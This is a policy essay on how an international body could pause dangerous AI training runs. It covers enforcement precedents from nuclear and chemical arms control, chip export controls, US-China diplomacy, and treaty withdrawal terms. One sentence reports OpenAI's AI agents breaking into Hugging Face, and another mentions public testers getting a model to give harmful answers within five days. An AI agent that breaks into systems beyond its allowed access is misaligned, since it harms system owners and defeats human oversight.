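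Polls about AI give only indirect evidence. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. The median shares who did were 53 per cent for the EU, 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. This suggests that many people would distrust a body run by Washington and Beijing from the start, although the question was about existing powers, not a new institution. In another 2025 poll, 64 per cent of 2,000 US adults thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or ever. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, commissioned the poll.

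People who want a dangerous project stopped may still object when foreigners give the order. A better survey would describe the test case and randomly vary whether the company was in the respondent's own country or a rival's. It would also tell respondents what their country would give up, because support for an international body means little if it disappears once people learn this.

### The danger of a body that could stop AI everywhere

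A body strong enough to halt dangerous AI training anywhere could itself become dangerous. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a totalitarian world government might last indefinitely, because it would have no foreign rivals to weaken it or to show its subjects a better way to live. An AI council would begin with far less power. But if advanced AI brings military and economic dominance, the council could determine who gains it by choosing which projects may continue.

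A power only to stop projects is safer than a power to build them, provided it applies to everyone. A council that halts nine developers and exempts a tenth has in effect created a monopoly. The Scher draft lets each Council member veto orders against itself, which can have the same result. The treaty could therefore require any exemption to be open to every developer that meets the same published conditions. It could also forbid the body to train frontier models or keep copies of the ones it tests, so that people who took control of the body would not gain a model of their own.

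Scher et al. warn that power could also become concentrated without any agreement, so the danger posed by the council has to be weighed against that risk. That danger depends largely on what the council can physically do. While its orders pass through national officials, it would need many governments to cooperate in any abuse of power, and any of them could refuse. Chips that a central office could switch off remotely would remove this protection. If engineers ever build such a system, several independent organs should each have to approve a shutdown, and the shutdown should end automatically unless they all renew it.

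## Preparing for refusal, non-membership and withdrawal

A government that can refuse to join in an abuse of power can also refuse a justified order. In the version of the test case without vetoes, the host's officials went against the council's decision and let the training run restart on day 72, with 46 days of training left. An organisation without its own force then has five main responses, most of which depend on decisions that governments make elsewhere.

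| Response | Who decides | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the refusal | The secretariat or the board | The host has already accepted the bad publicity |
| Suspend the state's rights, such as its vote | The members, usually by two-thirds | The state loses little that it values, or leaves |
| Refer the case to the UN Security Council | The board refers it, and the Council decides whether to act | A permanent member vetoes any penalty |
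| Restrict trade or the supply of chips | The governments of supplier countries | The state has what it needs, or buys it elsewhere |
| Leave action to individual members | Each government | They disagree, or each waits for another to bear the cost |

The last response has some legal backing. Under general international law, a country injured by another's breach may suspend some of its obligations to that country, provided the response is proportionate and involves no force. Lawyers disagree about whether countries not directly injured may do the same. The founders of an AI body could settle the question by stating in the treaty that an unlawful training run injures every member.

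Some penalties also make others harder to apply. A state that has lost its vote has less reason to stay, and once it has left, it no longer has to admit inspectors.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992. Within months, samples taken by IAEA inspectors suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The agency requested a special inspection in February 1993. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the treaty, which requires three months' notice. The agency's board reported the country to the Security Council on 1 April. China, which could veto sanctions, preferred talks, and in May the Council merely asked North Korea to reconsider.

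North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect. In October 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years but never carried out the special inspection.

The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. The board reported it to the Security Council again in February, but the Council did not impose its first sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea had exploded a nuclear device. Many governments do not recognise the withdrawal, and the treaty's members have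 never jointly decided whether North Korea is still one of them.

The inspectors did their job in this case, finding the discrepancy within the first year, but the members then disagreed about how to respond. Only a bargain negotiated outside the agency, by the country with the most to offer, stopped plutonium production for any length of time.

### Iran

The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council on 4 February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions 322 days later, on 23 December. That was quick by the Council's standards, but it was seven times as long as the host in the test case needs to finish its run. The Council had adopted four rounds of sanctions by 2010, and over the same years Iran went from testing a group of 164 centrifuges to installing thousands. From 2012, American and European measures against Iran's banks and oil exports hurt it much more than the Council's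 sanctions had, and in July 2015 it accepted limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief.

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal kept permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing the return of UN sanctions. Any participant that thought Iran was seriously in breach could trigger a 30-day period, after which the old sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution and so bring the sanctions back. Members of an AI treaty could similarly agree in advance on trade restrictions that would take effect unless they voted to stop them.

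The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran keeping to its limits, and in 2019 Iran began to exceed them. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States bombed three of them later that month, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. In August, Britain, France and Germany began the 30-day process for restoring UN sanctions. The sanctions returned in September, but Russia and China called the step invalid and refused to apply them. An automatic penalty can therefore avoid a Security Council veto, but it still needs customs officers and banks to carry it out.

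The interim accord of June 2026 allowed inspectors to return to Iran, but not to the key sites. In November, Trump still named a non-nuclear Iran among the aims he shared with Chinese president Xi Jinping, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Syria

On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. On 14 September it agreed with Russia, Syria's main ally, on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day. Two weeks later the OPCW's executive council set deadlines and the Security Council voted unanimously to make the plan binding. Inspectors arrived on 1 October, 41 days after the attack. The last of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals left the country in June 2014,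 during the civil war.

Syria's case moved much faster than any other here. The United States was threatening force, Russia wanted to prevent it, and both could accept the same outcome. The inspectors had no special powers over Syria that explain its speed.

Their agreement did not last. Another sarin attack killed more than 80 people in April 2017, and a joint UN and OPCW investigation held the Syrian government responsible. Russia used its veto that year to end the investigation. In April 2021 the convention's members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW, but the suspension changed little. Inspectors got real cooperation only after the government fell in December 2024.

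North Korea, Iran and Syria all lacked a veto in the Security Council, and all three depended on larger countries. The United States and China would be much harder cases. If either hosted the training run, nobody could impose on it the kind of terms that the United States and Russia imposed on Syria.

### Cutting off chips

Supply restrictions are the most promising penalty against a strong host because so few companies can make the equipment. Belfield points out that the nuclear goods under export control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making advanced AI chips have between one and three. Even the United States depends on foreign suppliers, since most of the chips its companies design are made in Taiwanese factories that use machines from a single Dutch firm. But Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence, so it would be reluctant to enforce restrictions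 against it.

US restrictions on China give some idea of how much chip controls can achieve. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened them to cover computing that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Before the change, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected rented foreign centres to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027 and smuggling another 7 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Suppose that enforcement was perfect and China lost 40 per cent of the total. If a country's computing otherwise doubles every six months, like the computation used for frontier training, the loss would set it back by

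6 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 4.4 months

That delay is useful, but it is far from a veto over Chinese AI. Enforcement will also be imperfect, and China can respond. It controls exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for chips and military equipment. On 24 November it extended a pause on its restrictions, and a Commerce Ministry researcher said China still had many options.

Long restrictions also encourage the target to do without the supplier. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they may buy under licence, because China was building its own chip industry. He thought that industry was probably many years behind. If he is right, governments should expect to lose the leverage of chip supply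 gradually. An AI body that planned to rely on this leverage in the 2030s might find that its most important target no longer needed foreign chips.

The US controls are also a national policy to stay ahead of China, which would have little reason to change its behaviour if the restrictions stayed in place whatever it did. To work as enforcement, the controls would have to end when a state complied, and the United States would have to let someone else judge whether it had.

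### Where the United States and China stand

The US government rejects any worldwide regulator. At an AI summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (The Star, *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit*, 2026). The United States took part in the UN's Global Dialogue in July, but only at working level, and its speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). On 19 November, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026).

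A day later he announced that he and Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of what they would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two statements are consistent if the US objects to institutions in which other countries have a say, rather than to all limits.

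The talks with China have moved in small steps:

- In May, at a summit in Beijing, the two governments agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.
- In September, in Washington, they agreed on a regular dialogue about risks and benefits and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents.
- In November, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that a human must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That is Bessent's account. Neither government put the agreement in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

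They expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. None of these measures includes verification or enforcement. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares them to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps to make accidents and misunderstandings less likely. Such a channel could be valuable if, for example, AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, because Washington would urgently need to convince Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. But officials would first have to agree on what counts as an incident and who answers the call. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

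US domestic policy has changed more than US diplomacy. An executive order in June set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and it ruled out compulsory licensing. On 3 December six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, met officials to discuss an accord with the administration. They agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, and to put minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If other governments adopted the same audit standards, an international body could later compare the results without having to persuade Washington to create a new system.

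China's public position is nearly the reverse. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said in the summer that China would work through the UN on the main questions of global AI governance (China Daily, 2026). In October its top diplomat, Wang Yi, said that China and the United States should discuss rules and standards that apply worldwide (Global Times, *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). China has also invited the United States to join its World AI Cooperation Organization (UA.News, *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*).

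Supporting global rules does not mean consenting to inspection, however. Chatham House, a British think tank, judges that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to model weights and training processes. The organisation China founded has no inspectors. China could therefore sign a declaration that the United States would reject and still refuse the powers that the test case requires.

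### Waiting for a crisis or starting with fewer members

Chatham House doubts that governments will build a strong system before a crisis. The United States hosts most of the leading companies and can regulate them at home, so it gains little from international limits. China will not open its laboratories, and many other countries care more about access to AI than about restricting it. A durable system may therefore emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing would clearly hurt politicians more than cooperating.

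History partly supports this view. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and exactly five months later governments adopted the convention on notifying others of nuclear accidents, which only obliges them to send a warning. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991 exposed a much more serious gap, but the protocol that widened inspectors' access took six years. After a shock, governments seem to agree faster on light duties than on demanding ones.

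Relying on a crisis is also risky because some kinds of crisis may not lead to a treaty. Chernobyl frightened everyone and gave no country an advantage. A crisis in which one country's model attacked another's power grid might produce retaliation instead. And if someone stole a dangerous model and copied it widely, a new power to pause training would not recover it. Supporters of an AI body can improve the chances of a treaty by drafting it and training some inspectors now, so that it is ready to adopt in the few weeks when governments are willing.

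Another approach is to start with the countries that are already willing, as Belfield's agency of US allies would. According to Chatham House's summary of his argument, Anton Leicht thinks coalitions built on what each country can contribute may eventually be stronger than those built on shared values.

No existing coalition combines strong influence over chip supply with a commitment to oversight. Pax Silica, the US-led technology alliance, had 24 signatories by June. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Those countries have a lot of influence over who gets chips, but the declaration covers securing the supply, not dangerous training runs. The governments behind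 the Call for Control want oversight but have much less influence over supply. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both documents and could propose that access to chips depend on basic safety duties.

A coalition without China can slow AI development only by a limited amount. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts that lead at about seven months. If a thirty-day pause delayed the coalition's progress by thirty days, it would use up roughly a seventh of the lead. A pause of several years would be impossible on Amodei's reasoning. The limit is partly psychological. When Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear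 answer. Coalition members could still share incident reports, test one another's models and keep a chip register without giving up any of their lead.

Countries outside the coalition could attract the developers it regulates, so members would need rules for their companies' data centres abroad as well as at home. Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. He wanted to keep investment in the United States, but the power to block foreign data centres could also stop a developer from moving a forbidden training run to a country with no rules.

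### How often states leave

Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas (2019) studied 493 international organisations since 1945 and found about 200 withdrawals, or roughly three a year. Governments were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of other members, whereas nationalism at home did not explain the pattern. One departure could also lead to others. An AI body would face both risks, because the United States and China already disagree about its purpose, and if either left, the other would lose much of its reason to stay.

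International organisations themselves also often end. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni examined 561 that governments had created since 1815 and found that more than a third no longer existed. External shocks such as wars were a leading cause, and new organisations with few members were among the most vulnerable. Julia Gray (2018) studied international economic organisations and found that only about 52 per cent were properly active. About 10 per cent were dead, and 38 per cent were what she called zombies, still operating but making little progress towards their goals. An AI inspectorate may be more likely to become a zombie than to be dissolved, because governments could keep it in existence while denying it the money and access it needs.

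Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the World Health Organization on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. Argentina announced about two weeks after Trump's order that it would leave too. In January 2026 the United States left the Paris climate agreement for the second time, and Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 more organisations and conventions, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Seven decades of data from a period when the leading power mostly supported these institutions may therefore understate the risk of withdrawal.

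The WHO's history also shows that leaving out an exit clause does not keep members in. Its constitution has none, yet the Soviet Union and its allies walked out in 1949. The organisation classed them as inactive members, and most came back in the later 1950s. In 1948 the United States reserved the right to leave on a year's notice if it first paid what it owed for the year. It left in 2026 with about $260 million unpaid.

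### Ending or relaxing an AI agreement

Most proposals to limit AI describe the restrictions in detail and say little about how they would end. Finke studied that question, assuming a ceiling on training computation that NATO countries and China had accepted while some less advanced states stayed outside. He compared the exit terms of earlier treaties on weapons and the environment, including these:

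| Treaty | Notice required | Use of the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years; the treaty then ended for everyone | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months | North Korea, in 1993 and 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | None |
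| Paris Agreement (2015) | One year, after an initial three | The United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | One year | None |

None of the surveyed treaties specifies a condition under which it would end because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly provide for a member that wants to leave early. Several let a country do so only if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk, but the country itself decides whether they have.

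An AI agreement needs a way to relax its limits once the danger has passed. Finke judges possible conditions by how accurately they track the danger, how easily everyone can verify them, how much sovereignty they leave to states and whether they have worked before. These aims conflict. A fixed date is easy to verify but has no connection to safety, while a condition such as "nobody can trick the model into giving harmful answers" tracks the danger better but is hard to establish. In one case Finke describes, testers attacked a system for about 3,000 hours and none got through on all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

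He proposes postponing the choice. The limits would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

That last step is the weak one. If an extension needs everyone's consent, a state that wants to resume training can reject every proposal until the limits expire, and its companies can stockpile chips in the meantime. The drafters could instead let the limits continue for two years unless two-thirds of the parties voted to end them. That would make the commitment more stable, but some governments would refuse to join because they could not be sure of getting out.

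The same trade-off applies to withdrawal by a single state. Finke would let a party leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. His example is a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, that acquires enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could be free of the limits by the time the outsider was ready. Four months is fairly short. About 70 per cent of the 86 agreements in a 2010 study by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau had longer notice periods. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

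A notice period should also be long enough that a government cannot leave in the middle of a dangerous run. Together the two requirements give

length of a training run < notice period ≤ time an outsider needs to catch up

For the test case, the notice period must be more than 96 days and no more than about 120, so four months just fits. If the run were longer or construction were faster, no period would satisfy both limits. Large-scale monitoring of chips would reveal an outsider's plans earlier, so members could safely accept a longer notice period.

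If the host in the test case gave notice on day 48, when the company found the dangerous capability, it would remain bound until day 168. The run would finish before then, so completing it would still be a breach. But a government that expected trouble could give notice 72 days before the run began and be free of its duties on day 48. The treaty should therefore keep those duties in force for any run that started before the withdrawal took effect. Under a similar rule in the nuclear ban treaty, a state at war when its notice expires stays bound until the war ends.
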